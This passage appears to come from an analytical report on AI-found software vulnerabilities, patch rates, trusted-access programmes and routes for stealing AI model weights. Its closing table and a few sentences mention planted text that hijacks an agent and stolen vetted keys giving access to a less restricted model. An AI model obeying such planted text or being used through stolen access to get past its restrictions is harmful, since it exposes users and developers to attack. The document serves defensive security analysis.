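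The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first month. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic separately scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and reviewers checked 1,752 of the findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical, so the model's severity ratings tended to be too high.

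Repairs depended heavily on who owned the code. According to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, companies using Claude Security, a scanning product built on the less capable Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had disclosed to them, and some asked it to slow its disclosures.

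| Date | Flaws reported to open-source maintainers | Patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 530, high or critical only | 75 | 14% |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,083 | 217 | 4% |
| 30 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The row for 2 November adds 4,866 reports without a recorded fix to 217 with one, both figures from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The later figures come from EconoTimes. The two totals are so close that they probably describe almost the same set of flaws. Maintainers may have fixed 412 of them in four weeks, or Anthropic may have caught up on recording older fixes, so the count may not be a reliable measure of how fast flaws are repaired.

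VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. It compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, a fix rate of 0.6%. This comparison is unfair to the maintainers, who never received most of the findings. In October, Anthropic said it had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand, and that a shortage of people to check them was holding it back. But VulnCheck is right that someone has to check the findings. Anthropic's OSS Scanner lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves, which passes the checking to volunteers such as curl's maintainers.

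VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 442 CVE entries attributable to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. Perhaps most of the flaws were unattractive to attackers, or perhaps defenders had fixed the most attractive ones first, so the low count doesn't show whether the project is working.

Anthropic plans to use a 30-day disclosure period for high-severity and critical flaws from January 2027, compared with the usual 90 days. A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow maintainers and warns users earlier. If a volunteer project has a long queue, attackers could also get the details before there is a fix.

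### Trusted access

Glasswing is a form of trusted access, in which a developer releases a model with fewer cyber restrictions only to vetted security workers. Anthropic was already doing this on a small scale in 2025, when it exempted some users from its filters after manually checking that their organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and had good information security. It has since opened a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals.

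OpenAI runs a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the company's principle that advanced capabilities should be widely available to defenders, with more access for those who have earned more trust. The first participants included Bank of America, Cisco, Cloudflare and Nvidia, and OpenAI offered $10 million in credits to teams such as Semgrep and Trail of Bits. By November it had promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months through Daybreak, its programme for security workers.

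The checks on a customer's own security are important because thieves will want these accounts. If the attacker in the OALABS case had copied a vetted customer's server, he might have gained access to a model that refuses fewer requests. Developers need to watch how trusted accounts behave after approval and, where they can, make stolen keys useless on other machines.

Trusted access also affects who can compete for bounties. An independent hunter may find it harder than a bank employee to prove that an organisation backs his work. A developer that wants outsiders to find flaws before attackers do has good reason to give hunters with a record of valid reports access to its best cyber model.

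### Who gains from better models

OpenAI believes that defenders can stay ahead if they act quickly, because they can let agents read their source code and can use the best closed models before comparable open-weight ones exist. It calls this head start the defender's window. Mozilla is more optimistic. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, it has argued that AI could eventually end the era of zero-days. If a program contains a limited number of serious flaws and its owner finds them all first, there will be none left for attackers to find.

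The first advantage applies only to code that the developer can read and attackers can't. That excludes open-source software, which both can read, and a supplier's private code, which neither can read. The advantage would also shrink if an intruder copied the developer's repository, as Hacktron might have been able to do.

Critics of the optimistic view add that defenders have to close every path because an attacker needs only one, and that repairs come too slowly. For example, Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built around the MCP standard for connecting agents. Suppliers had released fixes for the five flaws it had made public, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed.

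Defenders may have little time to act. When Glasswing began, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, told people to prepare for similar capabilities to be widely available in 6, 12 or 24 months. AISI later estimated that open-weight models lag four to seven months behind the frontier.

Whether maintainers can finish in that time depends on how many flaws each project has. Anthropic's 5,087 reports cover 680 projects, an average of 7.5 each. At two weeks per flaw, the average Techzine gives for serious flaws, a project with 7.5 flaws that fixed them one at a time would need 15 weeks, just within AISI's shorter estimate. A project with 20 flaws would need 40 weeks, which exceeds the longer estimate. These figures assume that no new reports arrive in the meantime, but curl has kept receiving them.

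Defenders therefore seem more likely to benefit in a developer's own code, where one company can find flaws, fix them and deploy the fixes, than in software the developer gets from others. The published figures can't confirm this because they cover the number of findings and patches, but not whether the patches came in time.

A better measurement would treat the release of each strong open-weight model as a deadline. The developer would keep dated copies of its systems, run the new model against the copies that predate the repairs, and list the serious flaws the model could find and exploit. The developer would then calculate the share of these flaws it had fixed on every machine before the model came out. A share that rises with each release means the developer is using the time before releases well, while a falling share means attackers are catching up, however many flaws the developer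 has fixed.

This test would miss flaws that only a more skilled attacker could find. An independent team could look for those by trying to reach a dummy file stored with the same protection as real weights, and record how much model use and how many working hours it took. If the effort required rose from year to year while models improved, defenders would be gaining. AISI or a similar body could publish the result without naming any flaw.

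### Routes that need a different defence

Better software wouldn't stop every thief. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that in October 2026 the authorities arrested a Saudi citizen on a charge of bugging a San Francisco conference room used by an OpenAI executive. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. Anthropic said in an earlier version of its policy that it would begin sweeping its offices for hidden devices, according to NBC Miami.

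The table below marks which attack routes each method can reach. The markings are judgements based on what each method can examine, and "partly" means the method covers some cases or only one stage of the attack. The bounty column follows Anthropic's exclusions, except for hijacked agents, where it follows OpenAI's rules. Developers have to defend against the routes in the last column with staff vetting, limits on each person's access, guards and help from the state.

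| Route | Bounty | Internal AI scanning | Hired testers | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaw in the developer's own code | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Published flaw that the developer has not patched | Partly | Yes | Yes | – |
| Exposed password or key | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Login token with too much access | Partly | Yes | Yes | – |
| Planted text that hijacks an agent | Partly | Partly | Yes | – |
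| Flaw in a supplier's hosted software | Partly | – | Partly | – |
| Malicious outside software package | – | Partly | Yes | – |
| Copying a model's answers to train a rival | – | – | Partly | – |
| Deceiving an employee | – | – | Yes | – |
| Employee who copies files he is allowed to open | – | – | Partly | – |
| Hidden microphone or doctored cable | – | – | Yes | – |
| Signals that leak from hardware | – | – | Partly | – |
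| Bribery, extortion or a planted job candidate | – | – | – | Yes |
| Armed break-in or military takeover | – | – | – | Yes |
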